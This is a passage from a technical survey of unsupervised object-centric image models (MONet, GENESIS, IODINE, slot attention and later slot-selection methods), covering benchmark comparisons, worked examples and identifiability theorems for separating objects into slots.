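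SPAIR, published by Crawford and Pineau in 2019, replaces the recurrent network with a convolutional one and divides the image into a grid of cells. For each cell, the network predicts whether there is an object and where it is relative to the cell. Objects are now assigned by location, so the cell nearest the cube describes the cube. However, SPAIR still processes the cells in order, and each box depends on the boxes already inferred in neighbouring cells. SPACE removes this dependence, so it can process all 256 cells of its 16 × 16 grid at once. Lin and colleagues report a large speed-up, with no loss of performance as the number of objects grows. But when an object lies across the border between two cells, the prediction for one cell can no longer take the other's into account.

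A grid limits the number of objects to the number of cells, and it uses computation on empty cells. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend grids for large images with many objects that overlap little, and AIR's whole-image approach for scenes that are mostly empty or have heavy occlusion.

During training, a box gets gradients only from the region it covers, so a box that misses an object entirely gets no signal about which way to move. A mask as large as the image gets gradients from the whole image, but it can also cover several separate objects. *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* (2019) describes a mask-based model that grouped all 36 aliens in the game *Space Invaders* into a single object.

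### Masks carved from what is left

Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, kept AIR's sequence but replaced the boxes with masks of any shape. Their model records what share of each pixel no slot has taken yet, which they call the scope. Let $r_k$ be the scope after step $k$, with $r_0=1$ at every pixel. At each step an attention network receives the image and the current scope, and outputs a fraction $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The new mask and the new scope are

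$$m_k=r_{k-1}\,\alpha_k,\qquad r_k=r_{k-1}\,(1-\alpha_k)$$

The last slot takes whatever remains, so the masks add up to 1. The calculation is the same as in stick-breaking, but the slots follow the order in which the network picks out regions, not their depth order.

A second network, a variational autoencoder, receives the image with each mask in turn. It encodes the region inside the mask as a vector and reconstructs the region from that vector, and the loss ignores errors outside the mask. It must also reconstruct the mask from the vector, so the vector describes the object's shape as well as its colours.

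MONet divides an image in a loop, one slot per step, so it can run for more steps than it did in training. Burgess and colleagues trained it with seven slots on rendered rooms that showed one to three objects. With nine slots, the same model separated six objects in a room, and also four objects of the same colour on a similarly coloured floor. Burgess and colleagues show these results in example images but do not score them.

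Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019), in *GENESIS*, objected that MONet runs a full convolutional network at every step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many components. They also objected that its attention network outputs a single answer instead of a distribution, so its loss is not a true lower bound on the log-probability of the image. GENESIS runs its sequential steps on short vectors instead of images. A recurrent network infers one vector for each mask, conditioned on the earlier vectors, and the decoder then produces all the masks in parallel. A second vector for each component describes its appearance, given the mask. The prior is also sequential, so the model learns which components tend to follow which.

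GENESIS learns an order for its components during training, without being given one. When Engelcke and colleagues used it to generate new rooms, it drew the floor and sky in the first step, up to three objects in the next three steps, and the walls in the last three. They suspect that the floor and sky come first because large, simple surfaces strongly affect the reconstruction loss. A variant that used a single vector for each component's mask and appearance drew all the foreground objects in one step.

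On ShapeStacks, a dataset of rendered block towers, GENESIS had an ARI of 0.73 over object pixels, compared with 0.63 for MONet. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

### Refining every slot together

When MONet carves up an image, a pixel that one mask has taken completely is no longer available to later ones, so an early mistake stands. IODINE can revise its decisions. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) describes the two models as sharing the same account of how slots produce an image and differing in how they infer the slots: IODINE starts with a rough guess for the whole picture and improves it in a fixed number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

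1. Draw a vector for every slot from the slot's current distribution.
2. Decode all the slots and composite them into an image.
3. Compare the result with the original, and compute how a change in each slot's distribution would alter the loss.
4. Pass these gradients and the current masks to a refinement network, which outputs a correction for every slot.

The slots start with different random vectors. If one slot reconstructs the cube slightly better than the others, it receives more weight there. The remaining error around the cube shrinks, so representing the cube in other slots would reduce the error less. Small initial differences can therefore grow until different slots represent different parts of the image. Greff and colleagues found that colour is a strong cue for this division, especially in the early rounds. When a scene can reasonably be divided in more than one way, the model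 can divide the same image in different ways.

Refinement takes a lot of computation and memory because every round decodes a full-size layer for each slot and then propagates gradients back through the decoder. Locatello and colleagues compared IODINE with slot attention on CLEVR6. A graphics card with 16 GB of memory could process 4 images at a time with IODINE and 64 with slot attention. On eight such cards, training took about seven days for IODINE and 24 hours for slot attention.

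### Slot attention

Slot attention also starts from random slots and refines them together, but it compares them with image features in each round and decodes them into pixels only once, at the end.

A convolutional network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $f_1,\dots,f_N$, one for each location, and adds information about the location to each vector. The model then draws $K$ starting slots $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from a single bell curve, whose mean and spread it learns in training. It updates the slots in rounds of three steps each.

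**Softmax over slots.** The model scores every slot against every feature and divides each feature among the slots:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q(z_i)\cdot k(f_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(q(z_l)\cdot k(f_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is slot $i$'s share of feature $j$, $q$ and $k$ are learned linear maps, and $D$ is the length of the vectors they produce. Each feature's shares add up to 1 across slots, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

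**Weighted mean over features.** Each slot averages the features in proportion to its shares of them, after another learned linear map $v$:

$$u_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(f_j)}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

**Gated update.** A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small learned network, combines the old slot with this average. For each number in the slot vector, it computes a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move from the old value towards a new one. Another small network then adds a correction to the result.

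Locatello and colleagues train with three rounds. They also rescale the features, and the slots in every round, to a standard mean and variance, which speeds up training. The final shares $w_{ij}$ form coarse masks, called attention masks. The decoder produces finer masks when it draws the image, and most published scores for rendered scenes use those.

All slots follow the same rules, so swapping the starting values of two slots swaps their results. Only the random starting values determine which slot represents a given object. The shared rules also allow the number of slots to change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with 7 slots on CLEVR6, then used 11 slots on scenes with up to 10 objects, and segmentation remained good.

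### A worked example

A simplified version, small enough to calculate, leaves out the learned maps and the gated update, sets each slot to its weighted mean, and replaces $1/\sqrt{D}$ with a sharpness of 5. In this example, the image has three features: two patches of the cube, both (1, 0), and one patch of the ball, (0, 1). Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6).

For a cube patch, the scores are 5 × 0.6 = 3 for slot A and 5 × 0.4 = 2 for slot B. The exponentials are 20.1 and 7.4, so A receives 73% of the patch and B 27%. For the ball patch the shares are reversed. Slot A's shares add up to 0.73 + 0.73 + 0.27 = 1.73, of which 1.46 comes from the cube, and its new value is (1.46/1.73, 0.27/1.73) = (0.84, 0.16). The next rounds repeat this calculation with the new slots:

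| | A's share of each cube patch | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| After round 1 | 73% | (0.84, 0.16) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| After round 2 | 89% | (0.94, 0.06) | (0.20, 0.80) |
| After round 3 | 98% | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.05, 0.95) |

If both slots started at (0.5, 0.5), each would take half of every patch and move to (0.67, 0.33), and they would stay identical. This is why the slots must start at random values.

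The direction of the softmax also matters. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights over the features add up to 1, and one slot's weights do not affect another's. With the same starting values, the first round happens to give the same result, but slot B then moves towards the more common feature, to (0.48, 0.52), (0.63, 0.37) and (0.88, 0.12). After five rounds both slots represent the cube and neither represents the ball. Locatello and colleagues found that normalising over the features instead of the slots significantly reduced performance in the full model too.

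### The models compared

On CLEVR6, slot attention and IODINE both score an ARI of 98.8% over object pixels, and MONet scores 96.2%. On multi-dSprites, slot attention scores 91.3%, MONet 90.4% and IODINE 76.7%. Locatello and colleagues measured slot attention themselves and took the figures for the other two models from published results. In one of their five training runs on Tetrominoes, slot attention failed by cutting the images into stripes, and they left that run out of the average.

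Yuan and colleagues ran ten models on six datasets, which range from handwritten digits to rendered scans of real objects. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over the six datasets. The first three columns are for scenes with as many objects as in training, and the last is for scenes with more objects. GMIOO combines the two main approaches by first finding boxes in sequence and then refining the slots in several rounds.

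| Model | ARI, object pixels | ARI, all pixels | Correct object count | Correct count, more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMIOO | 0.914 | 0.811 | 77% | 53% |
| MONet | 0.857 | 0.699 | 66% | 45% |
| AIR | 0.827 | 0.397 | 55% | 33% |
| SPACE | 0.765 | 0.678 | 44% | 27% |
| IODINE | 0.752 | 0.700 | 49% | 39% |
| Slot attention | 0.711 | 0.321 | 3% | 3% |
| GENESIS | 0.382 | 0.412 | 21% | 16% |

These results differ from those in the original papers. GENESIS beat MONet on ShapeStacks but is far behind it here, and slot attention matched or beat MONet in the comparison by Locatello and colleagues but is 15 points behind it here. This is probably because a model's settings suit the datasets its developers chose them for. A small lead in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one method of assigning pixels is better than another.

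Slot attention's 3% score for counting objects is partly due to how it treats the background. It has no variable for the number of objects, so Yuan and colleagues count its segments and subtract one for the background. When slot attention spreads the floor over all its slots, the spare slots are counted as objects too.

Slot attention nevertheless became the standard method, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its simplicity, efficiency and effectiveness. It also doesn't need a decoder to form groups. When Locatello and colleagues trained it to list the properties of objects in CLEVR scenes, using labels for the properties but not the outlines, its attention masks still had an ARI of 78.0%.

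### Slot attention as clustering

The simplified calculation above closely resembles k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. In soft k-means, the centres share each point according to its distance from them. Slot attention compares slots and features by their dot product instead, but

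$$\|z-f\|^2=\|z\|^2+\|f\|^2-2\,z\cdot f$$

so if all the slots have the same length, the one with the largest dot product is also the nearest. The two methods then divide the features in the same way, apart from a factor of 2 in the sharpness.

How much of the grouping comes from this clustering, and how much from the learned parts? Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, removed all the learned parts from the grouping step, which leaves exactly the version worked through above. They tested it on Pascal VOC with features from DINO, a vision network that other researchers had trained on unlabelled images. DINO divides each photograph into 196 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. Joy and colleagues kept it frozen, grouped the patches into six slots, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the patch features from the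 slots. They then replaced the grouping step with several alternatives. These are the scores of the attention masks, averaged over three training runs:

| Grouping step | mBOᵢ | mBO_c | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 38.3 | 40.8 | 0.186 |
| Simplified, no learned parts | 37.4 | 40.9 | 0.155 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 38.6 | 0.222 |
| K-means | 30.5 | 35.6 | 0.259 |
| Simplified, sum instead of mean | 19.2 | 23.0 | 0.499 |
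| Soft k-means on a sphere | 19.1 | 22.8 | 0.204 |

The simplified version comes within a point of slot attention on mBOᵢ and matches it on mBO_c. Its grouping step has nothing to train and DINO is frozen, so these masks come from clustering features that DINO had already learned, and training the decoder could not have improved them. This suggests that slot attention is largely doing soft clustering on such features. The gap is wider for the decoder's masks, where the simplified version has an mBOᵢ of 32.2 and slot attention has 35.3. Slot attention also reconstructs the features slightly better. Its learned parts therefore seem to improve what the slots contain more than the grouping.

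In an older experiment, Locatello and colleagues made essentially the same simplification on CLEVR6, but the ARI fell from 98.8% to 75.5%. Their convolutional network had to learn its features from scratch while also learning to group them, whereas DINO's features were already good. That may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differ in images, scores and decoders. Joy and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and one frozen set of features, and that three runs do not establish how much chance matters. They also did not test the learned parts one at a time. Their suggestion that the GRU works like a step size, making each move smaller, is a hypothesis.

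### The failure that wins on FG-ARI

In the fifth row of the table, each slot becomes the weighted sum of its features instead of the mean, so a slot with many features grows longer. A longer slot has larger dot products and takes even more features in the next round, while the other slots shrink towards zero. In one test with random points, only one of ten slots was still active after 12 rounds. On a photograph of a cat, two slots stayed active, one for the cat and one for the background.

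Joy and colleagues show that if the softmax is very sharp, this variant favours the grouping with the highest score, which is calculated by summing the features in each group, squaring the length of each sum and adding the squares. Two features of length 1 score 1 + 1 = 2 in separate groups. In one group they score $\|a+b\|^2 = 2 + 2\,a\cdot b$, which is 3 if their dot product is 0.5 and 1 if it is −0.5. The variant therefore merges features that are even slightly similar and separates only those that point in opposing directions. The mean prevents this because it does not grow with the number of features.

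The collapsed variant has about half the mBOᵢ of slot attention, yet its FG-ARI of 0.499 is the highest in the table and more than twice slot attention's. Joy and colleagues warn that FG-ARI ignores the background. Having few slots also helps on this dataset because of how ARI is calculated. Suppose a photograph contains only one labelled object, a dog. If the model puts even one dog pixel in a different slot from the rest, the numerator of the formula is zero and so is the score. If all the dog pixels are in one slot, the score is 1 by convention, even if the slot also contains background, so a model that puts the entire photograph in one slot would get a perfect score. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes VOC photographs as typically having one or a few prominent objects, so this case is probably common.

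The merged mask in the example of the cube and the ball scored 0 on FG-ARI because the metric penalises merging when a picture has several objects. It rewards merging when there is only one, so a high FG-ARI on photographs can mean either good segmentation or almost none.

### How many slots

Slot attention needs the number of slots to be set in advance. Two objects have to share a slot if there are too few, while several slots can divide one object if there are too many. For example, if two slots split a cube of 150 pixels into 90 and 60, the cube's best overlap with a single slot is only 0.6, even if the two slots together match its outline perfectly.

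For simple rendered scenes, the number of slots can be a rough upper limit on the number of objects. When Locatello and colleagues trained on CLEVR6 with 11 slots instead of 7, segmentation was only slightly worse. The number of slots matters more for photographs. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on COCO with 33 slots, one more than the largest number of labelled masks in an image, and its mBOᵢ was 25.5. Adding their method for selecting slots raised the same model's score to 36.7.

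Two methods from 2026 address the problem. Both build on models that apply slot attention to pretrained features, as Joy and colleagues did. The main models of this kind are DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features instead of the pixels, and SPOT, which adds a second round of training in which a new copy of the model learns from the first copy's masks.

**Merging slots.** *When Slots Compete* starts with a fixed number of slots and merges those that claim the same patches. To measure the overlap of two slots, it multiplies their shares of each patch and adds up the products. Call this sum $I$, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the two slots' total shares over all patches. The overlap is a soft version of IoU:

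$$\frac{I}{P+Q-I}$$

Merging starts only after the slots have become stable. The method merges the two slots with the largest overlap, recalculates the overlaps, and repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. This threshold comes from the distribution of overlaps seen in training. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted by the share of the image each holds, and its attention mask is the sum of their masks.

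If two slots each take half of every patch of the cube, their overlap is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. This is the maximum, because the shares of a patch cannot add up to more than 1. If the two slots instead divide the cube cleanly into left and right halves, their overlap is zero, although the cube is just as fragmented. The rule can therefore repair a fragmented object only when its slots share patches.

On VOC, merging slots raised DINOSAUR's mBOᵢ from 44.0 to 47.8. Merging only after training gave 46.0, so part of the gain requires no retraining. Switching off the surplus slots without merging them gave an mBO_c of 51.15, almost the same as the original 51.2, while merging gave 55.3. This indicates that the surplus slots contained useful information about their objects. On MOVi-E, merging doubled FG-ARI from 32.24 to 64.11, but SPOT's mBOᵢ rose only from 40.1 to 41.4. *When Slots Compete* cites the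 doubling as a reason to distrust FG-ARI.

**Selecting slots by quality.** QASA, the method of Ouyang and colleagues, starts with more slots than most images need. Earlier methods of this kind, such as AdaSlot, add a penalty for each slot in use, but this conflicts with the reconstruction loss, which favours using more slots. QASA does not change the loss and chooses the slots by a separate rule.

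The rule gives each slot a quality score. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest share of that patch, and its quality is the sum of its shares on the patches it wins divided by the sum of its shares on all patches. For example, a slot with 0.9 of each of the 50 patches it wins and 0.1 of each of the other 146 has a quality of 45/(45 + 14.6) = 0.76. A slot whose shares are spread more evenly, with 0.4 of each of the 50 patches it wins and 0.2 of each of the others, has a quality of 20/(20 + 29.2) = 0.41.

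During training, QASA adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches. It skips a slot if less than 30% of that slot's share lies on patches not yet covered by the chosen slots. Only the chosen slots have full influence on the reconstruction. After training, QASA no longer selects slots this way. It assigns each patch to the slot with the largest share and removes slots that receive no patches, so the number of slots varies from image to image.

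Ranking slots by quality accounts for most of the improvement. On COCO, choosing slots only to cover the image gave an mBOᵢ of 25.3, no better than using all 33 slots. Ranking them by quality raised it to 35.0, and also skipping redundant slots raised it to 36.7. SPOT with a fixed number of slots scored 35.0. On VOC, QASA scored 49.7 and SPOT 48.3.

The two methods can be compared where their papers report the same scores:

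| Model | VOC, mBO_c | MOVi-C, mBOᵢ | MOVi-E, mBOᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 51.2 | 42.4 | not reported |
| DINOSAUR with merging | 55.3 | 48.4 | 39.6 |
| SPOT | 55.6 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| SPOT with merging | 57.4 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| QASA | 57.9 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

QASA is slightly ahead on photographs, but on the rendered scenes it falls behind even SPOT without merging. It still beats AdaSlot there by a wide margin (AdaSlot scored 35.6 on MOVi-C and 29.8 on MOVi-E). Ouyang and colleagues think the number of objects varies less in rendered datasets, so a well-chosen fixed number of slots suits most images. QASA's results also depend somewhat on the upper limit on slots. On MOVi-C, where scenes have 3 to 10 objects, its mBOᵢ fell from 46.9 with a limit of 20 slots to 45.4 with 32.

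## Why learning to reconstruct an image should separate its objects

The training losses of these models measure how closely a copy matches an image and, in some models, how much information the slots contain. Neither quantity is defined in terms of objects. One slot could hold the whole scene, or every slot could hold half of the cube and half of the ball, and the copy could still be perfect. Competition for pixels will divide the image among the slots somehow, but it does not explain why the division should follow the objects. The usual explanation is that a model with limited capacity can describe a scene more briefly object by object. Since 2023, several theorems have also given conditions under which no other division is possible.

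### The shortest description

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues trace the economy argument to Geman and colleagues, who based it on the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best explanation of data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the model and the details it needs for each example. According to the survey, Geman and colleagues confirmed that the correct division of a scene into parts gives a shorter description than other divisions. Researchers used the idea to recognise handwritten capital letters before anyone applied deep networks to the problem.

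Suppose that the cube and the ball each come in 1,000 versions, which differ in position, size and colour. Specifying one version takes about 10 bits, so specifying both takes about 20. A single code for the pair also takes about 20 bits, because there are 1,000,000 pairs. Separating the objects simplifies the decoder, though. A decoder for whole scenes must be able to draw a million different pictures, while one that draws the objects separately needs only 2,000 pictures and a rule for stacking them. With a third such object, the first decoder needs a billion pictures and the second needs 3,000.

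Dividing the scene in the wrong place makes the code longer too. If one slot draws the left half of the cube and another draws the right half, both must encode the cube's position, size and colour, so the same 10 bits appear twice. In a variational autoencoder whose prior treats the slots as independent, the duplicate bits add about 6.9 nats to the KL term.

Models without a KL term can have limited capacity for other reasons, such as short slot vectors or a weak decoder. Yuan and colleagues add that random starting slots make reconstruction harder, which limits capacity further. In their tests, several slots usually reproduced images better than a single vector of about the same total length.

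### Widening the bottleneck

If limited capacity is the reason a model divides an image, adding capacity should stop it from doing so. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) tested this in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*. They varied the length of the vector that GENESIS uses for each component's appearance, using both the original appearance decoder, which has the same design as IODINE's, and a more powerful convolutional decoder. They trained 90 models in total, with five vector lengths for each decoder, three datasets and three training runs per setting.

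With the original decoder, GENESIS divided images into objects at every vector length from 1 to 256, with slightly worse segmentation only when the vector was very short. With the more powerful decoder, it separated objects only in a narrow range of short vectors. With longer vectors, it consistently put the whole image into one component. Its reconstructions could still be good, so reconstruction error did not reveal the failure.

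Engelcke and colleagues then trained each appearance decoder in an ordinary autoencoder, with one vector for the whole image. Training aimed at a fixed reconstruction error of 0.5655 and ran for at most 500,000 steps. These are the results on multi-dSprites:

| Length of vector | Original decoder | More powerful decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | error 0.5763 | error 0.5753 |
| 8 | error 0.5730 | error 0.5697 |
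| 16 | error 0.5697 | error 0.5660 |
| 32 | error 0.5676 | target after 79,000 steps |
| 256 | error 0.5674 | target after 8,000 steps |

The original decoder never reaches the target, and vectors longer than 32 hardly help. Its structure limits it, so GENESIS has to use several components however long the vector is. The more powerful decoder can draw the whole image from one vector of 32 numbers. It misses the target by a clear margin only at lengths of 8 or less, roughly the range in which GENESIS separated objects.

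Limited capacity explains why a model divides an image, but it explains less well where the model divides it. Engelcke and colleagues think limited capacity is enough when the parts of a scene are about equally complex. They are less sure about photographs of rooms, which combine plain walls with furniture of any complexity. A slot that can encode the pattern on an armchair can also encode several plain objects. *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, a 2022 paper, describes a failure called hyper-segmentation, in which a model groups small patches of similar colour, so that one slot holds pieces of several objects and each object may be spread over several slots.

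### Why reconstruction alone is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. A representation is disentangled if it keeps the independent factors behind the data separate, for example by using one number for the cube's position and another for the ball's.

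A small example shows why. Let $a$ be the position of the cube and $b$ the position of the ball, and let both follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The numbers $u$ and $w$ also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder can recover $a$ and $b$ from them and then draw the scene as before, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities. No number of images can therefore show whether $a$ and $b$ or $u$ and $w$ are the right variables. But $u$ and $w$ don't separate the objects, because if the cube moves from 0 to 1 and the ball stays at 0, both change from 0 to 0.71.

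In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) point out two ways around the problem. One is to restrict the decoder so that it cannot undo a mixture like $u$ and $w$, and the other is to restrict the distribution of the latent variables. Both aim for identifiability, which means that every model that meets the conditions and fits the data recovers the same latent variables, up to harmless relabelling. For slots, this means that each learned slot holds one object's variables and nothing about other objects. The slots can be in any order, and each can store its object's variables in any reversible form.

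### One slot for each pixel

The first theorem of this kind for objects came from Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. It makes two assumptions about how true slots produce images:

- Compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one slot. A small change to the ball's slot never alters a pixel that the cube's slot can alter.
- Irreducibility: no object splits into two parts that carry separate information.

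To make irreducibility exact, let $r(S)$ be the number of independent ways in which small changes to the slots can alter a set of pixels $S$. (This is the rank of the matrix of derivatives for those pixels.) An object is irreducible if, for every division of its pixels into $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$r(S_1)+r(S_2)>r(S_1\cup S_2)$$

Suppose the cube's slot has three variables for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. If each half of the cube depends on all three, the left side is 3 + 3 = 6 and the right side is 3. If a slot instead used two variables for a cube and the third for a ball, the left side would be 2 + 1 = 3, equal to the right side, so the slot, which contains two objects, would fail the test.

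The theorem also requires the model to reconstruct every image perfectly through a smooth, reversible encoder, to have a compositional decoder, and to have exactly as many latent variables as the process that generated the images. When all the theorem's conditions hold, each learned slot corresponds to exactly one object.

The proof counts capacity, and two objects are enough to see how it works. Let the cube and the ball have three variables each, and let the model have two slots of three numbers. Suppose slot 1 draws some cube pixels $C_1$ and some ball pixels $B_1$, while slot 2 draws the rest, $C_2$ and $B_2$. Three numbers can alter pixels in at most three independent ways, and the cube's pixels vary separately from the ball's, so

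$$r(C_1)+r(B_1)\le 3,\qquad r(C_2)+r(B_2)\le 3$$

The four terms therefore add up to at most 6. But irreducibility requires both $r(C_1)+r(C_2)$ and $r(B_1)+r(B_2)$ to exceed 3, so the four terms must add up to more than 6, which is a contradiction. The model also can't split only the cube and draw the whole ball with slot 1, because the ball would use all three of slot 1's numbers and leave none for its cube pixels. So each slot must draw one object.

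This is a strict version of the bottleneck argument, but it does not require objects to vary independently. In Brady and colleagues' example, a coffee cup makes a table more likely to be in the picture, although the two are separate objects. A joint code for cup and table could be shorter than two separate codes, so minimizing description length might merge them.

To test the theorem, they added a penalty to the reconstruction loss. For every pixel and every pair of slots, the penalty multiplies the strengths of the pixel's responses to the two slots, then sums these products. It is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. They trained 180 small models on artificial data with two, three or five slots, varying the penalty's weight. Models that reduced both the reconstruction error and the penalty recovered the true slots, while models whose penalty stayed high did worse.

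The next test used MONet, slot attention and an additive autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes. None of these models includes the penalty in its training loss, but slot recovery again tended to improve as the penalty and the reconstruction error fell. The models had four slots of 16 numbers each, far more than the five properties of each shape, so they did not meet the theorem's condition on capacity. Their slots also contained some information about other objects, which the decoder apparently did not use.

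### Images as sums

Lachapelle and colleagues allow several slots to affect one pixel, provided that their contributions add up:

$$x=\sum_k f_k(z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is slot $k$, and $f_k$ maps it to its contribution to the image. If the true process and the model both have this form, the model reconstructs perfectly, and some further conditions hold, then the model recovers the slots. The main further condition is that the $f_k$ are nonlinear enough, in the sense used in the proof.

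Take slots with one number each. Let $z_i$ be the true variables and $\hat z_1,\hat z_2$ two different learned slots. Because the model is a sum, its image has no term that combines $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, so the second derivative with respect to both is zero. The true process gives the same image, and applying the chain rule to it yields

$$0=\sum_i\left[f_i''(z_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_1}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_2}+f_i'(z_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 z_i}{\partial \hat z_1\,\partial \hat z_2}\right]$$

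Each $f_i'$ and $f_i''$ is a list with one entry per pixel. If none of these lists is a weighted sum of the others, the total can be zero only if every coefficient is zero. One of these coefficients is the product of the two first derivatives of $z_i$, so no true variable can depend on two learned slots. If the $f_i$ are straight lines, the $f_i''$ are zero and the argument fails. The model could then mix the variables, as in the example with $u$ and $w$.

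The experiments used images of two moving balls and compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one. The scores measure how well each learned slot predicts the position of its ball, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and are averages over ten training runs:

| Images | Additive | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move up and down | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Same models, both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
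| Balls move in both directions, independently | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Balls move in both directions, dependently | 99.9 | 78.1 |

The first two rows use a rank correlation and the last two use a different measure of prediction, so scores can be compared only within a row. Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so good reconstruction was not enough to separate even two balls. The additive decoder's average is below 100 in some rows mainly because a few training runs failed, but most runs recovered the positions almost perfectly.

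The second row tests a combination that never appeared in the training images, with both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder that has learned each ball separately can draw this combination, but the encoder also has to recognise it. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove that models handle new combinations if their decoders have a suitable structure and training keeps the encoder and decoder consistent.

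### Interactions of limited complexity

Objects affect each other's appearance in ways that a sum cannot capture, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) therefore propose the more general condition that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, the front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but the whole car can move without changing the shape of the street.

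Brady and colleagues measure the complexity of interactions between slots with a number $n$. If $n=0$, different slots never affect the same pixel, as in the 2023 theorem. If $n=1$, their contributions add up, as in additive decoders. If $n=2$, the image may also contain products of two variables from different slots, such as one object's brightness times another's position. In each case, no slot may split into two parts whose interaction is as simple as the interaction between slots. They prove that slots are identifiable for $n$ = 0, 1 and 2, under some technical conditions, and conjecture the same for larger $n$.

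The theory suggests penalising both the information in the slots and the interactions between them. The model uses a KL term for the first and an attention penalty for the second. Its encoder and decoder are transformers, networks that exchange information through attention, and each pixel divides its attention among the slots. The attention penalty multiplies together the shares of each pair of slots, so it is zero only when one slot receives all of a pixel's attention.

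The table gives two scores, averaged over three training runs. ARI is computed by assigning each pixel to the slot that affects it most. The concentration score is 100 if each pixel responds to only one slot.

| Model | Sprites, ARI | Sprites, concentration | CLEVR6, ARI | CLEVR6, concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Attention penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
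| KL term only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot attention, original type of decoder | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the KL term, which limits capacity and doesn't directly penalize interactions, though Brady and colleagues found that it can reduce them indirectly. The attention penalty adds a little, but using it without the KL term lowers both scores on CLEVR6. These results fit the older bottleneck argument at least as well as the new principle. Slot attention has the highest concentration on CLEVR6 partly because its decoder fails to draw the reflections between objects, which the transformer model reproduces.

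### Two overlapping bars

How do these theorems cope with occlusion? A row of ten pixels is enough to find out. The background is black (0). A grey bar of brightness 0.5 covers pixels 5 to 8, and a white bar of brightness 1 lies in front of it, covering pixels 2 to 5. Then the white bar moves one pixel to the right:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
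| Before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 6 shows the grey bar before the move and the white bar afterwards, so it depends on both slots. The theorems need smooth changes, so let the white bar slide gradually and cover a share $c$ of the pixel. If the grey bar has brightness $b$, the pixel's brightness is

$$x=c+(1-c)\,b$$

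With $c=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, $x$ is 0.7. Its derivative is $1-b=0.5$ with respect to $c$ and $1-c=0.6$ with respect to $b$. Both are non-zero, which breaks the rule of one slot per pixel. The mixed second derivative is −1, but it would be 0 if the contributions were additive.

The case $n=2$ allows products such as $c \times b$, but $c$ is not itself a latent variable. It depends on the white bar's position, staying at 0 until the edge reaches the pixel and at 1 once the edge has passed. The theorem allows only polynomial interactions between slots, and no polynomial levels off at both ends like this, so neither $n=2$ nor any larger $n$ covers this case.

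None of the three theorems therefore covers occlusion exactly. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge this for additive decoders, and they removed all images with occlusion from their data for balls that move in both directions. Brady and colleagues (2023) list the pixels along occluding borders as a limitation. Away from the borders the assumptions can still hold, since a pixel well inside the white bar depends only on that bar. But if the background has a slot with a variable colour, the same problem occurs along the outline of every object, even when no objects overlap. As stated, the theorems require their conditions to hold exactly and do not bound the error when a few pixels break them.

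A completely hidden object is a more basic problem, because all three theorems require the image to determine every slot. If the white bar moves to pixels 5 to 8, it covers the grey bar. The image is then the same whether the grey bar's brightness is 0.3 or 0.5, so no encoder can recover that brightness. Two identical objects cause a similar difficulty, because swapping their slots leaves the image unchanged.

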